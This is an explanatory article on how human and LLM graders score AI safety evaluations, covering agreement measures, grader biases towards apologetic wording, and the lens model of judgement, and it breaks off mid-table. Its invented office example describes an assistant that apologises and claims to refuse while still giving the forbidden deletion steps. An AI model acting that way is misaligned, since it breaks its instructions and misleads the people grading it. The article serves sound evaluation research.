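# Feedback to Human and Automated Graders in AI Safety Evaluations

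## Graders, ground truth and the kinds of feedback

A safety evaluation tests how an AI model behaves when something could go wrong, such as when a user asks it for dangerous help or when it has the means to do damage during an ordinary job. The test produces text or a record of actions, and a grader, which can be a person or a program, decides whether the model refused, for example, or deceived the user. The published result is the total of these decisions. The grader is often itself a large language model (LLM), the kind of system that runs a chatbot, because human graders are slow and expensive.

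Human and automated graders both make mistakes. One remedy is feedback, which is information about a grader's earlier judgements or about the task, intended to improve its later judgements. Psychologists have for decades run controlled experiments comparing kinds of feedback given to people predicting things such as baseball results or share prices. Comparable work on graders in AI safety is recent and much scarcer, so much of the vocabulary comes from psychology.

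### From a response to a score

In an invented case, an office gives its staff an AI assistant that can read and change files in a shared folder. One file holds the recipe for the office cake, and the assistant has instructions never to delete that file or help anyone else delete it. A tester poses as a member of staff and asks the assistant to delete the recipe. The response opens with an apology and a statement that the assistant cannot delete the file. Two sentences later, it gives the steps for deleting it by hand: open the folder, select the recipe, press delete, and empty the recycle bin.

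The grader has two labels, "refused" and "helped", and picks "refused" because of the apology. The tester repeats this with differently worded requests until the grader has labeled 200 responses. The assistant's score is the share labeled "helped".

Suppose that 50 of the 200 responses contain working instructions, and that 30 of those 50 also contain an apology. The other 150 apologise and give no instructions. A grader that goes by the apology alone will label 20 responses "helped" and report a rate of 10%. If giving the instructions counts as helping, the true rate is 25%. The grader labels 170 of the 200 responses (85%) correctly but misses 30 of the 50 cases that the evaluation was meant to find.

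Real graders make this sort of mistake. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) describes a simple text-matching detector that labelled fewer than 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

Such a detector is one of the three types of grader described in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models: code, models and humans. The guide also defines a task as a single test with its success criteria, a trial as one attempt at the task, and the transcript as the complete record of that attempt. The outcome is the state of the environment afterwards, which can contradict the transcript. For example, a flight-booking agent may end by announcing a booking when the database holds no reservation.

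Human and model graders usually work from a rubric, a set of written instructions that say what each score means. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses "autograder" for an LLM that scores one response at a time against a rubric, rather than picking the better of two. The report distinguishes this kind of grading from tasks with fixed labels, where the possible answers are tightly constrained and correctness is objective. The cake evaluation has only two labels, but the text being graded is open-ended, and the grader has to interpret it.

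### Three sources of ground truth

Calling a grader's label a mistake requires a reference answer to compare it with, known as the ground truth. The ground truth can be a checkable fact, a label experts agree on, or the majority view of ordinary raters, and the meaning of "accuracy" depends on which of these it is.

Sometimes the ground truth is a fact that can be checked, such as whether the assistant deleted a recipe from a folder. Accuracy is then the share of cases in which the grader's label matches the fact, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But someone still has to write the check, and can write it badly. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a set of tests for coding agents. If a task asks for a script without naming a file path, but the tests look for it at one particular path, an agent can do the work properly and still fail. The fact being checked may also be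 narrower than what the evaluation is meant to measure. In the cake case, the assistant explained the deletion but did not carry it out, so the recipe is still in the folder and the response counts as harmless if deletion is the only test.

Whether it *helped* is a matter of interpretation, which evaluators can ask experts to judge. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two domain experts, working independently, would reach the same verdict. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests how safely LLMs behave as mental health counsellors, two domain experts judged whether each sample was harmful without seeing the automated grader's predictions. The researchers dropped samples on which an expert gave a neutral verdict, leaving 86 in the consensus set. The grader's accuracy is therefore its agreement with the two experts on samples where they gave a definite verdict. The dropped samples were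 probably among the hard ones, so this figure may overstate how accurate the grader is overall.

Ordinary raters are easier to find. If five of them read the cake response, perhaps three will stop at the apology and label it "refused". That label becomes the ground truth, and the grader that was misled by the apology is now counted as accurate. Under a majority label, accuracy means predicting what most people would say. This is a sensible target for measuring how the public would take a response, but a poor one if the typical reader misses what an expert would catch.

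Disagreement between raters also limits how often a grader can match their labels. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable dynamics in AI, six annotators each judged whether 30 responses broke a particular rule, with two annotators for each of 90 responses. The two agreed on 80 of the 90 (88.9%). A grader can match only one of the two labels on each of the other ten, so it can match at most 170 of the 180 labels (94.4%). The study's automated grader matched 86.7%. This limit cannot be measured with a single annotator. The human check in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* had only one, who labelled 185 responses without seeing the automated labels.

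People can provide the ground truth or be graders measured against it. Dev and colleagues used experts' scores as the ground truth and compared the accuracy of nonexpert graders with that of the LLMs.

### What feedback can contain

From here on, we assume that experts supplied the ground truth, so the correct label for the cake response is "helped". We could give the grader at least five kinds of feedback. Two concern the single case, and both are called outcome feedback. The other three describe a pattern over many cases. This three-way division comes from a 1989 review by Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor. *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information* (Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues, 1992) then tested different combinations of the three in an experiment.

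| Kind of feedback | What it conveys | The message in the cake case |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback: right or wrong | A verdict on one judgement | "Your label for this response was wrong." |
| Outcome feedback: correct answer | The ground truth for one case | "The correct label for this response is 'helped'." |
| Cognitive information | The grader's own decision rule | "You labelled all 180 responses with an apology 'refused' and all 20 without one 'helped'." |
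| Task information | How the cues relate to the truth | "All 50 responses with working instructions count as 'helped', and none of the other 150 do. Adding an apology to the instructions changes nothing." |
| Functional validity information | How closely the grader's judgements track the truth overall | "Over the 200 responses, your labels correlate at 0.58 with the experts' labels." |

A cue is any observable feature that a grader may use. The cues here are the apology and the instructions. Psychologists usually write both the grader's rule and the true rule as numerical weights on the cues, in a framework called the lens model. They call the correlation in the last row "achievement".

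When there are only two labels, telling a grader that its answer is wrong reveals the correct one. On a scale from 1 to 5, four possibilities remain. In both cases the grader has to guess the reason, and it might conclude that long responses count as helping, or that responses mentioning a recycle bin do. Cognitive information reveals the grader's habit of trusting apologies but not whether the habit is bad, and a correlation of 0.58 shows room for improvement but not how to improve. Task information describes what to look for, but somebody must already know this. Evaluators can work it out from 200 expert labels, but they may have no such labels for a new kind of harm.

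The names need some care, because psychologists have not used them consistently. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, a pooled analysis of lens model studies, define outcome feedback as knowledge of the outcome of a judgement, which amounts to the correct answer. The participants of Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues (1991), in *Learning From Feedback*, also learned from "outcome feedback", yet they never saw a correct answer. They chose a number and received points according to the formula

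points = 500 − *a*(*Q* − *D*)²

where *Q* is the participant's choice, *D* the correct value and *a* the severity of the marking. Missing by 50 earned 475 points under lenient marking (*a* = 0.01) and cost 750 under harsh marking (*a* = 0.50). Someone who sees −750 cannot tell how much of it reflects a bad choice and how much a severe marker. As Hogarth and colleagues put it, feedback of this kind has an inferential function, informing people about the task, and an evaluative one, telling them how well they did, and it mixes the two up. A grader who hears only "wrong" about the cake response is in a similar position. Perhaps it misread the response, or perhaps the rubric is stricter than it thought.

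*Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices* (1995) divides outcome feedback into a simple form and one in the same format as the forecasting task. It distinguishes both from "performance feedback", an overall accuracy score with details of calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Benson and Önkal make the same distinction between outcome and performance feedback in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*. Of the kinds of feedback in the table, functional validity information is the closest to performance feedback.

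The term "cognitive feedback" is more ambiguous. Balzer and colleagues use it to cover cognitive information, task information and functional validity information together. Karelaia and Hogarth use it only for information about the judge's own decision policy, and count task information as a separate category. A claim that cognitive feedback improves judgement could therefore mean that people improved after seeing the rule that predicts the truth, or that they improved after seeing their own rule, which is a very different finding. The narrower names in the table avoid this ambiguity.

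### How feedback reaches a person and a model

A human grader who reads that apologies change nothing can remember it and apply it to the next response, without anyone having to change anything else. The grader may also misunderstand the message or soon forget it.

For an automated grader the route is longer, and a formula from Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, shows where it runs:

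*E* ← *P*<sub>LLM</sub>(*x* ⊕ *C*)

*E* is the verdict and *x* is the material to grade, here the cake response. *C* is the accompanying context, such as the instructions, the rubric and any earlier conversation, and ⊕ stands for combining *x* and *C*. *P*<sub>LLM</sub> is the model, which turns the combined text into probabilities for what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers fixed by training. Apart from random variation, the same model gives the same verdict on the same response in the same context, so feedback can change that verdict only by changing *C* or the weights.

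Feedback can enter *C* as an instruction, when somebody adds a rule to the rubric that a response with working steps counts as "helped" even if it also apologises. It can also enter as an example, when somebody adds the cake response and its correct label to the prompt. Developers can instead change the model's weights by training it further on many labelled responses. A correction typed into a conversation with the grader is also context, but it lasts only while that conversation stays in the prompt, so the error returns in a new call with the original prompt.

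Some kinds of feedback fit these routes better than others. Task information can go into a rubric almost word for word, and correct answers can serve as examples or training data. A bare "wrong" is harder to use. Either a training procedure can use it as a signal, or a person or a second model must work out what the grader misunderstood and write the new instruction. In the second case, much of the learning happens outside the grader, and a better result may owe as much to the skill of whoever rewrote the rubric as to the feedback.

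A rewritten rubric can also fix the known mistakes and nothing else. The line "any mention of a recycle bin counts as helping" would correct the grade for the cake response but be useless almost everywhere else. Only testing on held-out items, which are kept out of training and tuning, will reveal this. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, says that evaluators who adjust a test should use different data from those behind the final results, and should record each change, its reason and its effect. The guidance mainly covers capability tests and excludes adversarial testing of safeguards, but the reasoning for separate data also applies to safety graders.

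### Better graders and more graders

An evaluator can give a grader feedback to try to improve its judgements, or replace the grader with another. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that several LLM judges gave contrasting verdicts on the same input, and that the amount of disagreement varied with the safety criterion. Replacing the grader can therefore change an evaluation's result without any feedback.

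The other option is to combine the verdicts of several graders, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests as one way to make scores more reliable. Suppose three graders are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are (0.8³ = 0.512) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), so its accuracy is 89.6%. But if all three trust apologies, they go wrong on the same responses, so voting doesn't help there and the shared bias has to be corrected in some other way.

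If a team rewrites its rubric, moves to a newer model and adds two more graders in the same month, a rise in accuracy is weak evidence that the new rubric helped. To attribute the rise to the feedback, the team would have to compare held-out accuracy with and without it, keeping the model and the number of graders fixed.

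## Measuring agreement, and how well safety graders do

Feedback has worked if a grader makes fewer mistakes afterwards, but there are several ways to count mistakes, and they can give very different impressions of the same grader. Suppose experts have labelled 1,000 responses and found 50 harmful. An automated grader catches 30 of those 50 and also flags 40 harmless responses.

| | Experts: harmful | Experts: harmless | Total |
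|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: harmful | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Grader: harmless | 20 | 910 | 930 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The evaluation will report a harm rate of 7%, although the true rate is 5%.

### Two labels

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of responses on which the grader's label matches the experts':

raw agreement = matches / all responses = (30 + 910) / 1,000 = 94%

Raw agreement is easy to explain and works well enough when both labels are about equally common, but it provides very little information about rare harms because nearly all the agreement comes from the harmless responses. If 95% of responses are harmless, a grader could score 95% by labeling every response "harmless" without reading any of them.

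We can instead look at the harmful and the harmless responses separately:

sensitivity = harmful responses caught / all harmful responses = 30 / 50 = 60%

specificity = harmless responses passed / all harmless responses = 910 / 950 ≈ 95.8%

These two measures are useful when the two kinds of mistake have different consequences. A safety team may accept reading 40 false alarms but not missing 20 dangerous responses. Readers need both measures, since a grader can reach 100% sensitivity by flagging everything. Many papers call sensitivity "recall" and report it with precision, the share of flags that are right, which here is 30/70, or 43%.

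Cohen's kappa puts the comparison into one number and subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the raw agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement we would expect if the grader and the experts assigned labels at random, each at their usual rate. The grader labels 7% of responses "harmful" and the experts label 5% "harmful", so by chance they would both choose "harmful" on 0.07 × 0.05 = 0.35% of responses and "harmless" on 0.93 × 0.95 = 88.35%. That makes *p*<sub>e</sub> 0.887, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.47. The grader achieved a little under half of the possible improvement over chance agreement. The grader that labels every response "harmless" gets a kappa of 0.

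Researchers often describe kappa values in words. On the conventional scale, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Kappa varies with the share of responses that are harmful, so it isn't a fixed property of the grader, though these labels make it sound like one. If the same grader, with the same sensitivity and specificity, scored 1,000 responses of which 500 were harmful, it would catch 300 of them and wrongly flag about 21 others. Raw agreement would drop from 94% to about 78%, while kappa would rise from 0.47 to about 0.56.

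Something similar happens in real data. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a study of safety classifiers, compared one LLM judge with the human labels in two public datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF (16,422 items), raw agreement was 91.9% and kappa was 0.838. On WildGuardMix (11,708 items), raw agreement was higher, at 93.0%, but kappa was lower, at 0.766. Solving the formula for *p*<sub>e</sub> gives chance agreement of about 50% in the first dataset and 70% in the second.

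Chance agreement is also high when most of the material is harmful. In *MHSafeEval*, the test of LLMs as mental health counsellors, the grader's raw agreement with the experts ranged from 77.9% to 86.8%, but kappa ranged only from 0.327 to 0.387. Against one of the two experts, raw agreement was 80.0%, sensitivity 94.0% and precision 81.8%. It follows that this expert called about three quarters of the dialogues harmful, and that the grader agreed on only about 40% of the rest. Because the grader marks most of the harmless dialogues as harmful, a counselling model that became safer might not score much better.

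A simple safeguard is to print beside every raw agreement figure the score of a constant grader, one that always gives the same answer, as *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) does. In its set of 54 graded responses, seven broke the policy, so a grader that always answered "compliant" would match 47 of the labels, or 87%. The paper reports as a negative result that a small model running locally did about as well as a constant grader on most of the questions it had to answer, and badly on the rarer labels.

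### Scores on a scale, and more than two raters

Cohen's kappa is for two raters who both label every item. Krippendorff's alpha accepts any number of raters, copes with missing ratings, and can treat a near miss as less serious than a wide one:

α = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub> / *D*<sub>e</sub>

*D*<sub>o</sub> is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. The researcher decides how much each disagreement counts. For plain labels, any mismatch counts as 1. For numerical scores, a common choice is the squared difference, so confusing 1 with 5 counts sixteen times as much as confusing 1 with 2. In the example with 50 harmful responses, *D*<sub>o</sub> is 0.06 and *D*<sub>e</sub> is about 0.113, which gives an alpha of 0.47, the same as kappa to two decimals. With two labels and two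 raters, there is little reason to prefer alpha to kappa.

The usual correlation coefficient measures whether the grader's high scores go with the experts' high scores:

*r* = Σ(*g*<sub>i</sub> − *ḡ*)(*t*<sub>i</sub> − *t̄*) / √[Σ(*g*<sub>i</sub> − *ḡ*)² × Σ(*t*<sub>i</sub> − *t̄*)²]

where *g*<sub>i</sub> is the grader's score for response *i*, *t*<sub>i</sub> the experts' score, and the barred letters are the averages. It fits when the order of the responses matters more than the exact scores, for example when a team wants to read the worst ones first. It is also what psychologists mean by "achievement". But it ignores a constant error. Suppose the experts score four responses 1, 2, 3 and 4 for harm, and the grader scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is a perfect 1, though every score is wrong, and if a score of 4 triggers a review, the grader sends two responses to review where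 the experts would send one.

Normalised mean absolute error does register this. It is the average size of the miss, divided by the length of the scale:

NMAE = (1/*n*) Σ|*g*<sub>i</sub> − *t*<sub>i</sub>| / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

A grader that is always one point too high on a scale from 1 to 5 has an NMAE of 0.25. This measure fits when each score has a defined meaning, as in RAND's comparison of graders, where a rubric defined the levels and experts supplied the reference scores. But it has the same weakness as raw agreement. If 95% of the responses deserve a 1 and the rest a 5, a grader that always gives a 1 has an NMAE of only 0.05.

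### Correcting the harm rate without correcting the grader

Sometimes all that an evaluator needs is the right total, and for that the grader doesn't have to improve. If *p* is the true harm rate, the grader will report

reported rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

The first part is the harm it catches and the second is its false alarms. Anyone who knows the two error rates can solve this for *p*:

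*p* = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen formula and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. With our figures it gives (0.07 + 0.958 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.958 − 1) = 0.028 / 0.558, or 5%.

This corrects the total but not the individual grades. The 20 harmful responses that the grader missed are still labeled "harmless", and nobody can tell from the formula which ones they are. Removing harmful responses from a training set or studying how a model fails requires better labels, which have to come from a better grader or from people.

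The correction also requires precise error rates, especially for specificity when harm is rare. If the team had estimated specificity at 95% instead of 95.8%, the corrected rate would have been 3.6%, and at 93% it would have been zero. Sensitivity matters less here, but measuring it on only 50 harmful responses leaves an uncertainty of about 14 percentage points either way, which alone could put the corrected rate anywhere from roughly 4.0% to 6.7%.

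The grader's error rates must also be the same on the new responses. Suppose the team measures them on one model and applies them to another that apologises more, which lowers the grader's sensitivity from 60% to 40%. The true harm rate is still 5%. The grader now reports 6%, and the formula, using the old sensitivity, adjusts this to 3.2%, which is further from the true rate than the unadjusted figure.

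### When graders agree and are wrong

All these formulas measure agreement between two sets of labels, not whether either set is correct. Two graders that both judge by the apology in the cake case will have a kappa of 1 and make the same mistakes.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, measured how often the majority of a panel of LLM judges is wrong. They compared the majority vote of between 5 and 17 models with the reference answer on five general benchmarks, none of them about safety, and the majority was wrong on 19% to 37% of the items. They also built a score that uses the panel's behaviour, such as its sensitivity to a changed order of answers, to pick out the decisions most likely to be right. Even in the half of decisions that scored highest, the majority was wrong on 6% to 24%. They attribute this to the models' shared training material and habits of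 style, which can lead them to agree for the same wrong reason. On some of these benchmarks the reference answer is a human preference, so a majority counted as wrong hasn't always made a factual mistake.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) sorted responses by what the model did, such as complying, refusing or asking for clarification. The labels from three differently worded prompts for the same LLM judge agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.747. The final automated labels agreed with a human rater on 72 of 105 responses (68.6%), with a kappa of 0.564. They matched 35 of the 38 responses that the rater called compliance and 18 of the 21 refusals, but only 5 of the 27 that the rater called "safe help", which accounted for 22 of the 33 mismatches. So the judge was fairly consistent across prompt wordings but applied the "safe help"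 category differently from the rater. With only one rater, we can't say who was right about those 27 responses, and the paper says that its check doesn't establish what a consensus of people would have been.

Mistakes in the reference labels also hide real improvement. Suppose that 10% of the experts' labels are wrong, at random, and there are only two labels. A grader that is truly right with probability *a* will match the experts with probability

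0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*) = 0.1 + 0.8*a*

because it matches them when both are right and also when both are wrong. If feedback raises the grader's true accuracy from 80% to 90%, the measured figure goes from 74% to 82%, and a perfect grader would score 90%. If the experts and the grader tend to make the same mistakes, the measured figure will be too high instead.

The effect is worse when harms are rare. If the experts wrongly label just 2% of the harmless responses in the same set of 1,000 as harmful, the reference set will contain 69 "harmful" responses, 19 of which are actually harmless. A perfect grader would flag only the other 50 and so appear to have a sensitivity of 72%. Trying to raise that figure by giving the grader more feedback would teach it the experts' errors.

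Sampling error also makes agreement figures uncertain. With 100 validation items, a measured agreement of 90% is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way. Many of the checks that safety papers report use about this many items, which is enough to show that a grader isn't hopeless but too few to detect the improvement from a rewritten rubric unless it is large.

### Recent figures for safety graders

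In papers from 2026, agreement between automated safety graders and people ranges from about 0.3 to above 0.9 on kappa or alpha. We shouldn't use these numbers to rank graders across papers, because the share of harmful items differs between studies. Comparisons within a single paper are fairer, and in those, agreement is higher when the question is more definite.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that look up documents before answering, reports the highest agreement. Its grader, Claude Opus 4.7, only had to judge whether each response matched a summary of the expected unsafe answer. On 100 examples, it agreed with one annotator 96% of the time (kappa 0.92) and with the other 95% of the time (kappa 0.90). The annotators' kappa with each other was 0.94, which leaves the grader almost no room to improve. However, the grader returned an empty label for about 5% of all 6,920 responses,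 and the researchers counted these as "false". Counting empty labels this way can shift the reported rate as much as the grader's errors do.

*IndicSafeEval* (2026) tests models against persuasive harmful requests in Indian languages. It found kappas of 0.84 for Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 for Marathi when it reduced the scores to safe or unsafe. Agreement on the finer scale was lower in each language.

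Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, asked seven yes-or-no questions about each of 64 replies to users with symptoms of psychosis, for a total of 448 judgements. Two people answered independently, with a kappa of 0.80, then resolved their disagreements to produce the reference labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro's kappa against these labels was 0.75, a Qwen model's was 0.68 and Kimi K2's was 0.56. The majority vote of the three scored 0.74, so adding the two weaker judges did not improve on Gemini alone. Agreement varied more between questions than between models. Gemini matched the reference labels perfectly on whether the reply failed to suggest professional help, but the panel's kappa was only 0.34 on whether the reply embellished the user's delusion. Reese and colleagues attribute this difference to how abstract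 the second question is. They also note that their two raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training, so the reference labels aren't fully expert labels.

The same contrast appears in *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026), which simulated long conversations between chatbots and distressed users. Five trained annotators scored 180 turns between them, and 158 of those turns had at least two raters. This uneven coverage is a good reason to use Krippendorff's alpha.

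| What the raters scored | Alpha between people | Alpha between people and the LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming a delusion | 0.773 | 0.734 |
| Enabling harm | 0.821 | 0.720 |
| Directing the user to help | 0.881 | 0.818 |
| Validating emotions | 0.402 | 0.549 |
| Giving unsolicited advice | 0.492 | 0.371 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.273 | 0.311 |
| Encouraging elaboration | 0.386 | 0.327 |

People agree well on the three safety measures, and the judge comes close to them. They disagree so much on the four empathy measures that we can learn little about the judge from a low score. Feedback can't improve the judge much on these measures until people agree on what they mean by, say, dismissing an emotion.

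The judge sometimes agrees with people more than people agree with one another, as it does here on validating emotions. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found the same for both the final answers of reasoning models and the written reasoning that came before. Three people and two LLM judges scored 80 texts from 1 to 5 on twenty safety principles, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as unsafe. For the reasoning, kappa was 0.708 between judges and people and 0.623 between people. For the final answers, it was 0.741 and 0.683.

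The judges' higher agreement with people could reflect greater consistency rather than greater accuracy. If two people each make random errors on 10% of items, they will agree with each other on 82% of items (0.9² + 0.1²), while a grader that applies the same standard without error will agree with each of them on 90%. If the shared standard is mistaken, the judge will apply the mistake consistently too. For the reasoning, the two judges also agreed with each other slightly more (0.717) than they did with people.

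The 1,600 pairs of text and principle come from only 80 texts, so they carry less information than 1,600 separate texts would. Li and colleagues also balanced the sample across types of failure, whereas most responses in their full evaluation were mild. As in the worked example, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity could have a lower kappa on the full evaluation.

The largest of the human checks on whole conversations is in *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models notice dangers that build up over an everyday task, such as reusing a chopping board that held raw chicken. Claude Opus 5.5 graded each conversation using a note that described the danger and the expected safe behaviour. On 300 randomly chosen conversations, its safety verdict matched the human one on 269 (89.7%), and its helpfulness verdict matched on 264 (88.0%).

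Deng and colleagues don't report kappa, but we can estimate it. Across the sixteen models, the grader rated 57.4% of conversations safe. If the sample was typical and the human graders rated about the same share safe, chance agreement would be about 51% and kappa about 0.79.

The human verdicts may not have been independent of the grader's. The paper describes people auditing the grader's judgements and inspecting the disagreements case by case, but it doesn't state whether they labelled the conversations before seeing those judgements. People are more likely to accept a verdict that comes with a plausible reason, and rechecking only the disagreements can resolve them without revealing any mistakes that the person and the grader share. The 89.7% is therefore best read as how often people accepted the grader's verdict on review. The experts in *MHSafeEval* labelled blind, which may explain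 part of the gap between its modest kappas and the higher agreement figures elsewhere.

Claude Opus 5.5, which was also the grader, ranked first on safety with 92.65%, just ahead of GPT-6 Sol with 92.48%. Because the grader disagreed with people on one conversation in ten, a gap of 0.17 points is too small to show which model is safer, particularly when one of the two was grading itself.

### Apologetic and long-winded answers

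Good agreement with people doesn't show what a grader is responding to. If most of the safe responses in a validation set contain an apology, a grader that looks for apologies will do well on that set and fail on another. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested for this by changing the wording of responses but not their content.

Eleven models from the Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral families judged 2,303 pairs of responses to 576 prompts about misinformation, toxicity, self-harm, sexually explicit content and child sexual abuse material. The models and human annotators each chose the safer response in a pair or called it a tie. The models agreed with the human verdict on 62% to 71% of pairs. On the 108 pairs about self-harm, no model reached 60%, and the lowest agreement was 47%.

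These figures are worse than the ones from 2026, but a three-way choice between two responses is harder than a yes or no about one. The judges also had only a short prompt with two examples, while the annotators had training, a detailed rubric and many examples. When two responses were equally safe, the annotators were supposed to choose the better written one, while the judges were supposed to call a tie. Some of the disagreement probably comes from these different instructions rather than the judges' ability.

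For the first wording test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added an apology and a statement of refusal to the start of a response and asked the judge to compare the result with the original. The rest of the text was identical, so the right answer was always a tie. The score was the percentage of pairs in which the judge preferred the apologetic copy minus the percentage in which it preferred the original. A judge with no preference scores 0, and one that always prefers the apology scores 100. Nine of the eleven judges scored between 39 and 97. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, with 97 in the table of results and "up to 98%" in the text. Command R Plus showed almost no preference, at −2, and the smaller Command R preferred the original more often, at −49.

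Later papers have misread the 98% figure. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026), for example, states that apologetic language can "flip" safety preferences by up to that amount. But the two texts in each pair are equally safe, so the grader has no earlier preference to flip, and even a slight liking for apologies can decide its choice in every pair.

In the second test, which is closer to real use, the judge compared responses from two different models, and the researchers added the apology to all of one model's responses. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, this moved that model's win rate by 15 percentage points, and with four other judges by 10 to 13. That is much less than 98, but still enough to reverse the ranking of two similarly safe models. Swapping which response came first had an even larger effect on some judges, up to 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku.

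Length mattered far less. Command R rewrote the responses to be wordier without changing their meaning. In the first test, most of the judges that were affected preferred the shorter version, by up to 25 points. In the second, no win rate moved by more than about 2 points. These results go against the common belief that LLM judges reward long answers. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that the longer answers in earlier studies may also have been better.

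The judges that agreed most with people were not the most robust. Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement, 71%, and a score of 66 on the first apology test. Command R Plus, which hardly reacted to apologies, tied for the lowest agreement, 62%. A panel of three judges, chosen partly so that their leanings would cancel out, reached 70% agreement and was much less sensitive to wording than most single judges, but apologies and position still affected it.

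The eleven judges date from 2023 and 2024, and graders such as Claude Opus 5.5 are several generations newer, so we can't infer from these scores how strongly a current grader is biased towards apologies. But the first test is easy to repeat, because we know in advance that the correct answer is a tie and so don't need human labels. A team can run it before and after giving its grader feedback to see whether the grader has stopped relying on the apology or has only learned the answers to the validation set.

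## The lens model and the baseball prediction experiment

A grader that relies on apologies gives one cue too much weight and another too little. Psychologists have a standard way of measuring these weights and how much the wrong ones reduce accuracy. It goes back to Egon Brunswik, who pointed out that people can seldom observe the thing they want to judge. A doctor, for example, observes a fever and a sore throat and has to infer the infection. Brunswik pictured the cues as a lens, with the truth on one side and the judgement on the other. Cues vary in how closely they are connected with the truth and in how much the person uses them.

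Most experiments built on this idea follow a procedure described in *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999). A person sees a few cues, predicts a number or a category, and repeats this over many cases. Some cues are more useful than others. The researcher knows how the cues relate to the correct answer, often because the researcher invented the task, and can compare that relationship with how the person uses the cues.

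### The lens model equation

Suppose a student predicts how many games each of 60 baseball teams won in a season, using three cues: runs scored, runs conceded and fielding errors. Linear regression finds the weighted sum of the cues that comes closest to the actual wins. We can run a second regression to find the weighted sum that comes closest to the student's predictions. This gives two formulas:

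*Y*<sub>e</sub> = β<sub>e1</sub>*X*<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>e2</sub>*X*<sub>2</sub> + β<sub>e3</sub>*X*<sub>3</sub> + ε<sub>e</sub>

*Y*<sub>s</sub> = β<sub>s1</sub>*X*<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>s2</sub>*X*<sub>2</sub> + β<sub>s3</sub>*X*<sub>3</sub> + ε<sub>s</sub>

*Y*<sub>e</sub> is a team's actual wins (e for environment) and *Y*<sub>s</sub> is the student's prediction (s for subject). The *X*s are the cues, the βs are their weights, and each ε is the difference between *Y* and the weighted sum. We'll write *Ŷ*<sub>e</sub> and *Ŷ*<sub>s</sub> for the two weighted sums.

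Achievement, *r*<sub>a</sub>, is the correlation between the wins and the predictions. To keep the algebra short, rescale both so that they have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Their correlation is then simply the average of their product:

*r*<sub>a</sub> = average of (*Ŷ*<sub>e</sub> + ε<sub>e</sub>)(*Ŷ*<sub>s</sub> + ε<sub>s</sub>)

Multiplying out the brackets gives four products, but two of them average to zero. Regression always produces leftovers that are uncorrelated with the cues, and so with any weighted sum of the cues. Since both formulas use the same cues and the same 60 teams, *Ŷ*<sub>e</sub>ε<sub>s</sub> and *Ŷ*<sub>s</sub>ε<sub>e</sub> both drop out:

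*r*<sub>a</sub> = average of *Ŷ*<sub>e</sub>*Ŷ*<sub>s</sub> + average of ε<sub>e</sub>ε<sub>s</sub>

The average product of two quantities centred on zero equals their correlation times their two standard deviations. Let *R*<sub>e</sub> be the correlation between the actual wins and their weighted sum. After the rescaling, *R*<sub>e</sub> is also the standard deviation of *Ŷ*<sub>e</sub>, which leaves √(1 − *R*<sub>e</sub>²) for ε<sub>e</sub>. The same goes for *R*<sub>s</sub> and the student. If *G* is the correlation between the two weighted sums and *C* the correlation between the two leftovers, we get the lens model equation, which Tucker published in 1964:

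*r*<sub>a</sub> = *G* · *R*<sub>e</sub> · *R*<sub>s</sub> + *C* · √(1 − *R*<sub>e</sub>²) · √(1 − *R*<sub>s</sub>²)

| Term | What it measures | What lowers it in the baseball example |
|---|---|---|
| *r*<sub>a</sub>, achievement | How closely the judgements track the truth | Anything in the rows below |
| *G*, matching | How well the judge's weights match the true ones | The student cares too much about fielding errors |
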